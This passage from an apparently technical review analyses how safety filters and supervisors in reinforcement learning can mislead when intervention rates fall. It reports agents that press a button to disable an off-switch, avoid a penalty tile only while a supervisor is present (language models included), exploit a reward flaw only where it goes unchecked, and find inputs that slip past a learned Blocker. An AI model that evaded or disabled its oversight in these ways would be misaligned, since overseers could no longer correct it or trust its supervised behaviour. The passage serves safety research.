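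Markgraf and colleagues attribute the trouble in the obstacle task to the difficulty of weighing performance against safety. The form of the penalty may also contribute. It depends on the square of the correction, so 100 corrections of size 0.1 add up to the same penalty as one correction of size 1. A policy can therefore reduce its penalty while triggering the filter more often. The reward in this task also fell sharply at high weights, as one would expect if the robot stopped making progress and kept pushing gently against the filter.

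In the opposite case, a TD3 agent trained on a pendulum averaged 0.01 interventions without any penalty, probably because the upright position that earns the most reward is also at the centre of the safe region. The reward would then have favoured safe proposals regardless of the filter.

### Obstacle avoidance with and without the filter

Yang and colleagues trained four versions of a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. One version trained with the filter, one with the penalty, one with both and one with neither. The researchers measured success in 1,000 random test environments. For the two versions trained with the filter, they ran the tests both with the filter and without it.

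| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter on, the two versions that had trained with it performed almost identically. Without it, one lost about 6 percentage points and the other 60. The version that trained with the filter but no penalty also did worse alone than the version that trained with neither. Both had a separate, small penalty for collisions in their reward, but a learner rarely incurs that penalty when a filter prevents its collisions.

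The table counts a run as successful if the robot reached the goal. Unsuccessful runs can therefore include timeouts, which aren't unsafe, so the table gives only an upper limit on the unsupervised failure rate F. That limit is 7.3 per cent for the version with the filter and penalty, and 61.3 per cent for the version with the filter alone. The second version's true failure rate could be much lower if many of its unsuccessful runs were timeouts.

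The policy's success without the filter came almost entirely from the penalty. Training with the filter as well as the penalty raised that success from 91.9 to 92.7 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance in 1,000 environments. In a second test, Yang and colleagues trained the robot with random disturbances to its movement. The policy trained with both the penalty and the filter then succeeded in 91.7 per cent of environments without the filter, against 87.6 per cent for the policy trained with the penalty alone. That gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test environments, but it might change if the training were repeated, and Yang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs. The filter's more obvious benefit was during training, when it prevented safety violations and made learning faster.

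Yang and colleagues also trained a policy for a humanoid robot in simulation with both the filter and the penalty, then ran it on the physical robot without the filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, whereas with a policy trained with neither measure it caught its feet on them and stumbled. These trials show that a policy can work without its filter outside simulation, but Yang and colleagues don't report the number of trials or collisions, so readers can't estimate a failure rate. They also didn't test the filter-only version on the robot, so the trials cannot show whether the penalty mattered as much there as in simulation.

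### How often the filter must have intervened

Yang and colleagues do not report an intervention rate, but their results imply a minimum. As the previous section explained, a frozen policy behaves identically with and without the filter until the first trigger. An episode without a trigger therefore has the same outcome in both settings, and the success rates can differ by no more than the share of episodes with a trigger:

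success with the filter − success without it ≤ I.

For the version trained with the filter alone, the difference is 98.8 − 38.7 = 60.1 percentage points, so the filter must have intervened in at least about 60 per cent of its test episodes, give or take a few points for sampling error. For the version with both filter and penalty, the minimum is about 6 per cent.

So the level of the per-episode intervention rate would have been a clear warning about the first policy, but its trend could still have been misleading. If the filter had intervened in every episode early in training and in 60 per cent of episodes at the end, the rate would have fallen by 40 per cent while the policy remained unfit to run alone. A per-step rate could look even more reassuring.

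This calculation also shows that an intervention count can detect a policy that constantly relies on corrections, because its intervention rate will stay high. The count is much less informative about a policy that rarely needs a correction but fails every time it needs one and doesn't get it, because the count does not measure h.

### A drone that could not fly without its filter

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) gives a more extreme example. A simulated drone has to follow a figure-eight path for 5 seconds. At each of 250 time steps it earns up to 1 point, depending on how close it is to the path, so a perfect flight earns 250. A predictive safety filter keeps the drone's position, speed, tilt and rotation within limits.

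One group of policies was trained without the filter. The other was trained with the filter, a penalty on the squared size of each correction, and a rule that episodes start only in states from which the filter can find a safe continuation. Each version was trained five times and tested from 100 safe starting states. The table shows the average returns, where α is the weight of the correction penalty.

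| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter off, the policy trained at α = 1 almost completely lost its ability to follow the path. Its return of 11.2 is what a drone would earn by following the path perfectly for less than a quarter of a second and then earning nothing. Yet with the filter on, it scored higher than the policies trained at α = 10 and α = 100, so someone choosing a policy by its supervised performance would have picked it.

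The difference in average return again gives a minimum intervention rate. The filter can change a flight's return by at most 250 points. At α = 0.1, the averages differ by 201.4 points, so the filter intervened in at least 81 per cent of flights. At α = 1, the minimum is 73 per cent. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report neither the number nor the size of the corrections, so readers cannot check how far the actual rates exceeded these minimums.

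Every version broke at least some of the limits when it flew without the filter, although heavier penalties reduced the number of violations. With the filter on, no version broke any during testing. Comparing returns alone would not have revealed this difference at α = 10 and α = 100, where they are practically the same with and without the filter. The task partly explains the violations, because the position limits are 5 per cent tighter than the figure-eight. A drone that follows the path perfectly therefore leaves the permitted area, and loses no reward by doing so.

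At α = 10, the standard deviation of the return is also much higher without the filter (50) than with it (14), so some flights must have gone much worse than others. At α = 100 the standard deviation without the filter is 19, but the average return is about 8 points lower. The weight that performs best under supervision is therefore not the most reliable without it.

A suitable penalty weight also doesn't carry over from one robot to another. A weight of 1 was far too small to keep this drone from depending on the supervisor, but large enough to ruin performance in Markgraf and colleagues' obstacle task. The right weight depends on the task's reward per step and on the units of the action, which are rotor thrusts for the drone and accelerations in the obstacle task.

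Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on, though they were not trying to produce a policy that could fly alone. They note that learners can become dependent on a filter, citing three earlier papers. One of these, by Dunlap and colleagues, is about satellite docking with run-time assurance, the aerospace term for a mechanism that checks and overrides a controller's commands. It is also one of a few studies in which researchers try to phase the filter out during training.

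### Dependence or lack of skill

A policy that fails without its supervisor may be bad at the task, in which case it would have done just as badly if it had been trained without a supervisor. Its failure does not necessarily mean that supervision harmed it by making it dependent. The distinction matters because more training might fix a lack of skill but could leave dependence unchanged.

Distinguishing dependence on the supervisor from a general lack of skill requires training policies with and without the supervisor and testing each in both settings. The drone study includes all four combinations. A policy trained without the filter earned 222.1 without it, so the learning algorithm could find a policy that follows the path. Policies trained with the filter and a light penalty earned over 210 with it, so a general lack of skill does not easily explain their collapse without it. They had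 probably learned to fly a drone whose tilt and speed the filter kept within limits, and had no useful response once those grew larger. However, the filter-trained policies also had different starting states in training, so the comparison does not completely isolate the filter's effect.

The navigation results are less clear-cut. Success fell from 98.8 to 38.7 per cent when the filter was removed, but the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty succeeded only 51.4 per cent of the time, about 13 percentage points more. The drop therefore overstates how much the policy came to depend on the filter through training. Most of it reflects poor obstacle avoidance, which the filter had hidden and the unfiltered policy largely shared. Yang and colleagues did not test the unfiltered policy with the filter switched on. If it had also reached about 99 per cent, that would confirm that the filter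 can make even a poor policy look good.

A policy with a 38.7 per cent success rate is unfit to run without the filter, whatever the cause, but the cause affects what to do next. If the policy has come to depend on the filter, the designer has to change the training, for example by adding a penalty or by including some time without the filter in simulation. If the policy lacks skill, longer training or a better reward may be enough.

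### When the supervisor resets the learner

The experiments of Turchetta and colleagues raise the same problem with resets instead of filters. In their lunar-landing simulation, a student has to land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground that changes in every episode. The student observes its position but not its distance from the ground. Two interventions, Narrow and Wide, each move the student to a safe state and set its velocity to zero when it leaves a funnel-shaped region around the pad, or when it is above the pad and its tilt or vertical speed becomes dangerous.

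Turchetta and colleagues trained ten students under each intervention, ten without supervision, and ten under an optimised curriculum that starts with Narrow and later switches to Wide. They then tested all the students without interventions. They repeated the experiment with students with noisy sensors and students with a smaller neural network, reusing the same curriculum. The first column below gives the average number of failures per student during training, for the standard students only.

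| Supervision during training | Training failures | Test failure rate, standard student | Test failure rate, noisy sensors | Test failure rate, smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.0 | 30.0% | 32.4% | 15.9% |
| Wide | 3.4 | 17.6% | 14.0% | 17.6% |
| Optimised curriculum | 1.6 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 6.6% |
| None | 1,228.8 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 6.1% |

These test figures measure F directly, so they are more useful here than success rates or returns. (The figure of 30.0 per cent may be slightly off, since the reported success rate for the same students is 72.4 per cent and the two add up to more than 100.) Among the standard students, those trained under Narrow had the fewest failures during training, an average of one, but the highest failure rate in tests, almost a third. Students trained without supervision failed more than a thousand times during training and had the lowest failure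 rate in tests.

Learners do not have to fail often to become safe. Students trained with the optimised curriculum came within 3 percentage points of those trained without supervision, with fewer than two failures per student. With noisy sensors, they did slightly better than the unsupervised students. The situations a student experiences before its test seem to matter more than how often it fails.

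Turchetta and colleagues say that Narrow makes exploration easier but keeps the student out of large parts of the state space, so the student learns quickly and then stops improving. They say that Wide is closer to the original environment but makes exploration harder, so learning is slow. In the terms used above, the Wide students mainly lacked skill and might have caught up with more training. The Narrow students had stopped improving, and more training under the same intervention would probably not have helped. Because each rescue stops the spacecraft in mid-air, they may also have had little practice at recovering from a fast or tilted descent.

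The study's clearest case of dependence comes from the ice grid. Turchetta and colleagues periodically froze each student's policy and tested it without the teacher. Students trained only with soft resets, in which they lost a single step, learned to find the goal but then stopped improving. Turchetta and colleagues attribute this to soft resets letting students recover from mistakes in a way that the real environment does not. The training algorithm penalised these students for being rescued too often (more than 0.1 trigger visits per episode on average), but this evidently did not prevent the plateau.

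Students trained only with hard resets did not explore enough to reach the goal, because each mistake sent them back to the start. The optimised curriculum used soft resets until the students could find the goal and then switched to hard resets, so the conditions at the end of training were closer to those of the test.

The lunar-landing results do not include the students' performance with the teacher present, so we cannot tell how much safer the students appeared under supervision than they were without it. A Narrow student that landed safely in 99 per cent of supervised episodes would be a strong example of dependence, but one that landed safely in only 75 per cent would have looked unready even with the teacher present.

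Of the designs tested without a supervisor, SAILR penalises rescues most heavily, since each one ends the learner's episode with a penalty. Wagener and colleagues report that in simulated robot tasks it learned policies that performed well and could run safely without intervention. It also had far fewer unsafe episodes during training than standard methods. The result is consistent with the other experiments, in which policies did badly alone when rescues had carried little or no penalty, and it is a counterexample to the idea that supervised training inevitably produces dependence.

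### The intervention rate in these experiments

None of these experiments directly tests whether a falling intervention rate predicts safe behaviour without the supervisor. A direct test would need to measure both the intervention rate and unsupervised safety in the same policies at several points in training. Markgraf and colleagues plot interventions during training, but they always test with the filter on. Yang and colleagues and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switch the filter off but do not report how often it had intervened. Turchetta and colleagues measure performance without the teacher throughout training on the ice grid, but their main results omit the intervention rate. All the supervisors were automatic, so the experiments include no data on human operators, whose own behaviour may change during training.

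The missing experiment would not be difficult to run in simulation. One could save the policy at regular intervals, run each saved copy with and without the filter from the same starting states, and plot I and F together. Both curves might fall, as a designer would hope, or F might level off while I kept falling. The second pattern would mean that the remaining triggers had become more dangerous or that missed failures had become more common. Counting the failures that occurred without a preceding trigger would distinguish between these explanations.

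The teacher used by Turchetta and colleagues comes closest to testing the intervention rate this way. Before each possible switch, it measures the student's reward and how far its rate of trigger visits exceeds the cap. It moves on to the next intervention when the reward is high enough and the excess is low enough. The teacher found these thresholds by trying different values on a series of students, 30 for the ice grid, and measuring how well each one performed at the end of training with no teacher present. The intervention rate helped the teacher decide when a student was ready for the next stage because earlier students' unsupervised performance had shown which thresholds worked.

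## Learning to avoid the supervisor's triggers instead of the danger

When researchers switched the supervisor off, policies that had been penalized for each correction usually performed better than unpenalized ones. But the penalty only teaches the learner to avoid whatever predicts it. That may be the danger, a feature that happened to be near the danger during training, or any part of the room where the supervisor ever intervened. Avoiding any of these can reduce the intervention rate to zero.

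### Three policies with no interventions

Suppose a robot has to cross a room seven squares long and five squares wide, moving one square at a time. It starts in the middle of one short wall, and its goal is the middle of the other. One square of lava lies halfway between the start and the goal, and the four squares that share an edge with it have a red floor. The robot earns a reward of 50 for reaching the goal. If it steps on any of the four squares next to the lava, the supervisor ends the attempt and subtracts 10. We can compare three policies that the robot might learn.

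The lava policy treats lava as deadly and keeps a square away from it where there is room. The red-floor policy takes the shortest route that stays off red floor. The stay-put policy never leaves the start, and it can arise early in training, when the robot is still clumsy. If nine attempts in ten end in an intervention and one reaches the goal, the average attempt earns 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 10 = −4, while standing still earns 0.

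All three policies have an intervention rate of zero. The success rate distinguishes the stay-put policy from the other two, but the lava policy and the red-floor policy both reach the goal every time, in ten moves. Those two behave differently only when something in the room changes.

| Change | Lava policy | Red-floor policy | Stay-put policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is no longer red | Goes round the lava as before | Goes straight into the lava | Stays at the start |
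| A gust pushes the robot onto the square in front of the lava | Steps aside and goes round | Steps forward into the lava | Has no learned response |
| Lava runs from wall to wall, with a gap of one square | Crosses through the gap | Never crosses, because the gap is red | Stays at the start |

The gust is fatal under the red-floor policy because lava isn't red. From the square in front of the lava, a step forward onto the lava takes the robot off the red floor and is also the shortest way to the goal. In the last row, the red-floor and stay-put policies are safe but useless. If the engineers respond by raising the reward for crossing, the robot may start moving before it has learned anything about lava.

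The robot has no obvious way to learn the lava policy under this supervisor. Every supervised attempt stops on a red square beside the lava, so the data fit "avoid red floor" and "avoid lava" equally well. The robot would need information from elsewhere, such as a simulation where it can fail or a map that labels the hazards.

The room example is invented, but there is experimental evidence that an agent can learn a route past a danger without learning to respond to the danger itself. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, to reach a goal beyond a lake of lava, then shifted the bridge over the lake by one square. An agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. After the change, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for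 the whole episode. The experiment had no supervisor, so it shows poor generalisation, not trigger avoidance.

Newer systems can do better on the same task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on a text version of the task, and the models' validation reward closely tracked their training reward as it rose.

### How interruptions bias learning

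A learner may avoid triggers even if the designer attaches no penalty to them. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot has an incentive to stay indoors, although its designer considers fetching more important.

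Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic algorithms, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After a step that earns r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate towards

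Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action executed next.

If the supervisor overrides the next action, Sarsa's estimate includes the effect of the override, whereas Q-learning calculates its estimate as if the learner will be free to take the best action.

An example with two states and a discount factor γ of 0.5 shows how Sarsa and Q-learning differ. In the first state, the learner can stay for a reward of 0.9, or earn 1 by moving to the second. In the second state it can again earn 1, but the supervisor may force it to take an action worth nothing. Without interruptions, always choosing the reward of 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and always staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If the supervisor interrupts every visit to the second state, moving there is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, less than the 1.8 from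 staying. Sarsa therefore learns to stay, and its intervention rate falls to zero. Q-learning still values the move at 2, so it keeps moving and the supervisor keeps interrupting it. Sarsa has not become any safer, because the example contains no danger.

The result for Q-learning holds only under two conditions, which are awkward for a safety supervisor trying to prevent trigger avoidance. One is that the learner must sometimes be free to act where the supervisor would normally intervene, because otherwise it can't learn the value of its own actions there. Orseau and Armstrong let the probability of interruption approach 1 gradually. In one of their schedules it can be 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, so the supervisor would stand aside about 200 times in the first 10,000 visits. That might be tolerable if the robot would only get wet in the rain, but not if it could fall off a cliff.

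They also assume that the designer has specified a correct reward function. If the reward does not penalize collisions, a learner that ignores interruptions gets no signal that collisions are bad, so training will not teach it to avoid them. Penalties on corrections are useful because they make the learner respond to the supervisor, which is what safe interruptibility is meant to prevent.

### Which learners avoid the supervisor

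Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about the best policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy and learns about the policy it follows. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction does not explain why the two respond differently to interruptions. A variant they call virtual Sarsa is also on-policy, but it ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does, because its update draws the next action from the learner's own policy even if the supervisor executed something else. Standard Sarsa, which they call empirical Sarsa, uses the executed action and so takes future interruptions into account.

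They also distinguish two ways of avoiding a supervisor. A learner can avoid states in which the supervisor would override it, or enter those states and behave so that the supervisor does not react. Empirical Sarsa creates an incentive only for the first. Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and favour those with the highest total reward, create an incentive for both.

Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small environment where the learner chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. In either setting, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the learner enters reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real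 task and the learner receives a penalty of 3. The environment sends the learner to the setting it did not choose 10 per cent of the time to guarantee exploration.

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The percentages below follow from those policies and the 10 per cent rule.

| Algorithm | Chosen setting | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Episodes with an intervention | Episodes with the flaw exploited in reality if the supervisor is absent |
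|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | About 90% | About 90% |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | About 10% | About 10% |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | About 0% | About 90% |

Evolution strategies have the best intervention record, but they actually exploit the flaw as often as Q-learning would without a supervisor. If exploiting the flaw counts as a failure, the supervisor misses almost all of their failures, with m at about 0.9. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite earning less, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. A high intervention rate can be useful evidence that the reward is wrong.

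A learner may even be able to disable the supervisor. In the off-switch environment of Leike and colleagues, the way to the goal passes through a square where the supervisor stops the robot half the time and holds it there until the episode's 100 steps run out. A detour leads to a button that disables this mechanism. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the route lengths as 8 steps without the button and 12 with it. The robot gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. Without the button, it scores 42 if it gets through and about −100 if the supervisor stops it, for an average of about −29. With the button, it scores 38 every time. A2C learned to press the button, which reduces the intervention rate from 50 per cent to zero. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, learned a policy that the interruptions did not affect.

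A model can also score well in this environment because it misunderstands the task. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, one of the language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested without further training, scored close to the maximum on the environment's safety measure. Its written reasoning shows that it walked straight onto the interruption square because it mistook the square for an item to collect.

### Fewer encounters with hazards

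Learning to avoid the supervisor's triggers also changes how often the learner meets a hazard. In the earlier figures for the room-crossing robot, this change halved interventions per episode, while interventions per hazard encounter stayed the same. Interventions per encounter can even rise while interventions per episode fall.

Suppose a robot meets 100 hazards in its first 100 episodes and the supervisor intervenes in 40 of them. The robot then learns to keep to the emptier parts of the building, where it meets only 10 hazards in 100 episodes, and the supervisor intervenes in 5. The number of interventions has fallen eightfold, but the rate per hazard has risen from 40 to 50 per cent. The exposure effect is the fall in interventions that comes from meeting fewer hazards. If the robot's next job brings it back to one hazard per episode, the supervisor will have to intervene about 50 times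 in 100 episodes, compared with 40 at the beginning.

The rise from 40 to 50 per cent does not prove that the robot has become worse at handling hazards. With only 10 encounters, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the later rate runs from about 19 to 81 per cent. The remaining encounters may also be the hardest ones, which no detour can avoid. But the figures give no evidence of improvement, and having fewer encounters makes any improvement harder to detect. It also slows improvement, because the robot now gets a tenth as much experience of hazards per episode.

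### Less practice at recovery

When a robot trains without help, it sometimes gets too close to a box, brakes late or turns the wrong way, and learns from what happens next. If a supervisor always takes over at 20 centimetres, the robot never finds out what its own actions would do from there. It may still learn from the supervisor's fallback actions, if the algorithm can use them and the designer keeps them in the training data. If the supervisor instead resets the robot to the start, there are no fallback actions to learn from.

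The robot can also lose skills it had early in training. Many algorithms learn from a store of recent experience. In Leike and colleagues' experiments, Rainbow's store held the latest 10,000 steps, or 100 episodes of maximum length. If the last near miss happened more than 100 such episodes ago, the store no longer contains any. The neural network keeps changing as it learns from other situations, with no check on whether it still responds well to a near miss.

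This raises h, the unrescued failure probability. The increase may matter little as long as triggers remain rare. If I is 0.02 and there are no missed failures, raising h from 0.25 to 0.9 raises the unsupervised failure rate from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. But if a slippery floor raises I to 0.2 after withdrawal, the same increase in h raises the failure rate from 5 to 18 per cent.

Placing the triggers therefore involves a trade-off. A wide margin catches more dangers in time and keeps m low, but it leaves a larger region where the learner has never had to act for itself. In the lunar-landing task of Turchetta and colleagues, the interventions made it hard for the spacecraft to reach the natural end of an episode, so the students had less opportunity to learn what a complete landing involves.

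### When avoiding the triggers is enough

A robot can stay out of lava without recognizing it. In the room with the red floor, the trigger squares surround the lava and the robot moves one square at a time, so the coverage condition from the earlier analysis holds. A frozen policy that never enters the trigger squares cannot reach the lava, whatever rule it follows. As long as the room stays the same, the policy that avoids red floor is exactly as safe as the policy that avoids lava.

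Avoiding triggers can even be better than reacting to the danger itself. Leike and colleagues describe two reasonable approaches to their lava task: sensing the lava and responding to it, or following the route that stays as far as possible from where the lava was in training. They value the second approach because it protects the robot from changes that happen between sensor readings. Even a robot that detects lava perfectly could be blown in by a gust if it walked along the edge, and staying a square away would give it some room for error.

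This defence of trigger avoidance depends on conditions staying the same, but removing the supervisor can change them even if the robot stays in the same building. For example, the robot may have learned to avoid red tape that engineers put around hazards so that the supervisor's cameras could find them, and the engineers may remove the tape along with the cameras. Removing the supervisor also removes the penalty for taking a short cut past a hazard, so a robot that keeps learning may gradually return to that route.

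When the supervisor is withdrawn, other things often change too, because the robot is moving from training to real work. A heavier load or a more slippery floor can push it into trigger states that its policy would normally avoid, where it has had little practice. A new task may also require it to pass through those states deliberately, which is quite likely if the engineers removed the supervisor because it was blocking useful work. The red-floor policy would then either fail to do the job or, if the engineers retrained it to cross red floor, lose the only rule that kept the robot out of the lava.

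### Policies that depend on the supervisor's presence

Withdrawing the supervisor can also change behaviour directly, if the policy can observe the absence. The absent-supervisor environment of Leike and colleagues tests this. A short cut to the goal crosses a tile that loses the agent 30 points when a supervisor is present and none when it is absent. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see when it is. The designers want the agent to avoid the tile in every episode, so a hidden score always subtracts the 30 points. By the figures in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the safe route scores 41 on both measures, while the short cut without a supervisor scores 47 on the visible measure and 17 on the hidden one. A2C and Rainbow both learned to take the short cut when the supervisor was absent. Çağatan and Zhao found a similar gap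 in language models after reinforcement learning. Their largest, a 14-billion-parameter model, reached a visible score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Always taking the short cut would give an average visible score of 32, so the model had probably learned to avoid the tile mainly when the supervisor was present.

Such a policy is effectively two policies, so its supervised episodes are not evidence of how it behaves unsupervised. But the agents in these experiments had trained in both conditions and had earned more by taking the short cut when the supervisor was absent. *Parenting* (2019), which trains an agent on human feedback, used a similar grid but trained only with the supervisor present. With the supervisor removed, the policy remained optimal in 96 of 100 trials, and in the other 4 the agent ran into a wall. Removing the supervisor changed little else in that grid, so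 the result may not carry over to a robot whose surroundings look very different without the operator. It does suggest that any unsupervised episodes in training should penalise unsafe behaviour as much as supervised ones do. Otherwise, the agent can learn to behave safely only while it is supervised.

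## Danger that the supervisor does not see or count

A learner can also stop triggering the supervisor by moving from dangers the supervisor detects to dangers it misses. Suppose the room-crossing robot has two short cuts to choose from. Each saves time worth 5 points but carries a 10 per cent chance of a collision, which loses the robot 20 points, so an uninterrupted short cut is worth 3 points on average. The supervisor blocks every attempt at the first short cut, and the robot loses 10 points each time, but the supervisor's sensor does not cover the second short cut.

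Early in training, the robot tries each short cut in 10 per cent of episodes, so I is 0.10 and m, the chance of a failure with no trigger before it, is 0.01. Later it takes the second short cut in every episode, so I falls to zero and m rises to 0.10. Without the supervisor, the early policy would fail in 2 per cent of episodes and the late policy in 10 per cent.

Coverage, the share of dangerous situations in which the supervisor would intervene in time, has fallen from a half to zero, although nobody changed the supervisor. This coverage drift happens because engineers design or train a supervisor around the situations they know about, mostly those that early policies produced, and later policies reach other situations. Training also favours behaviour that goes uninterrupted, whether it is safe or the supervisor fails to detect the danger.

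### Human oversight in three Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues encountered this problem in *Trial without Error* (2017). They trained agents to play three video games and defined a catastrophe in each. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game, blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe and substituted a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and supervise the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. They set its threshold to avoid missing catastrophes, accepting some false alarms.

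| Game | Catastrophe | Result without oversight | Result with human and Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.005 deaths per frame | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

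The Road Runner figure comes from the second version of the Blocker. In this game, an agent can earn more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of Level 1, where points are easier to get than on Level 2. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

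Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed because this position looks unlike the others. They describe the agent as randomly searching for inputs that the Blocker misclassifies. The agent can find these inputs without a model of the Blocker. It tries many ways of dying, the Blocker stops most of them, and training reinforces the ones that get through. The researchers plot deaths and reward but not the number of blocked actions, so we can't tell whether interventions fell as deaths rose. The problem was easy to notice because the game recorded every death independently of the Blocker.

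The Pong results show that a supervisor can work despite drift. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe by agents with other designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The zone is always at the bottom of the screen, so a new policy has few ways to make the danger look unfamiliar.

Even in Pong, the agent still attempted about 0.012 catastrophes per episode after it had mastered the game. The rate was 0.003 with learning switched off, and zero when the agent also took its most probable action every time. During continued learning, the probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from experiences that have become rare. In a comparison group, they removed the blocking after the human phase but kept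 the penalties. Catastrophes became infrequent, but their rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the three games.

### Learned filters outside their training data

Many newer filters use a safety critic, a network that estimates the future risk or cost of an action. Its errors can be systematic. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates of two established training methods with true costs, calculated as averages over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low in the tested environments.

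Such critics underestimate risk partly because of how they learn. Suppose two actions each carry a true risk of 5 per cent, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 3 or 7 per cent. If the training rule uses the lower estimate, on the assumption that the learner will take that action, it uses 3 per cent three times out of four and 7 per cent otherwise, which averages 4. The error then spreads to the estimates for earlier states. States with underestimated risk look safe, so a learner seeking reward enters them. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same combination of severe underestimation and poor constraint satisfaction in another algorithm. These critics guide the learner rather than override it, but a filter that relied on the same estimates would let through too many unsafe actions.

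The data can also come from the wrong policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a standard procedure in which a critic learns only from the actions of a cautious backup policy, although it must evaluate the task policy's actions once the filter is in use. If there is a bag on a table, for example, the backup policy may never grasp it, so the critic has little data for evaluating what happens when the task policy drags the bag along.

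*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies filters that use a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action. In one example, a simulated car has to avoid a region that its training data never entered. When the model predicts the result of driving into the region, it shows the car jumping to a safe place, so a filter that relies on this prediction would not intervene.

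Their remedy, UNISafe, trains several predictors and measures how much they disagree. It treats strong disagreement as a failure to avoid, even if the predicted images look harmless. In their main simulated test, a robot arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three, leaving the top block on the bottom one. The researchers ran the same task policy from 1,000 starting conditions under different filters.

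| Filter | Steps with an intervention | Attempts that failed | Attempts that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41% | 1% |
| CQL (cautious training, no uncertainty estimate) | 2.3% | 33% | 4% |
| LatentSafe (known failures only) | 7.2% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 37.7% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe variant that also counts ordinary randomness as uncertainty | 50.9% | 18% | 28% |
| COMBO (cautious training, no uncertainty estimate) | 54.8% | 41% | 12% |

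The learner is identical in every row, yet the intervention rate ranges from 2 to 55 per cent of steps. An engineer who replaced UNISafe with LatentSafe would see interventions drop by about four-fifths and failures rise by half. A high rate is no proof of good coverage either, since COMBO intervened in more than half of all steps and the robot failed as often as with no filter. (The failures include attempts in which the filter intervened but could not save the stack, so these percentages are not m.)

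UNISafe's statistical guarantee limits only false alarms. The researchers set the disagreement threshold so that familiar situations rarely exceed it. They had no labelled examples of unfamiliar danger, so they cannot guarantee a limit on how often such danger stays below the threshold.

*CrossSafe* (2026) tests a filter on unfamiliar robots. With robots used to train the filter, the collision rate fell from 64.1 to 39.8 per cent. With robots not used in training, it fell only to 49.8 per cent, and the filter intervened in just 9.2 per cent of control steps. Someone who saw only the intervention rate might conclude that the planner seldom needed help.

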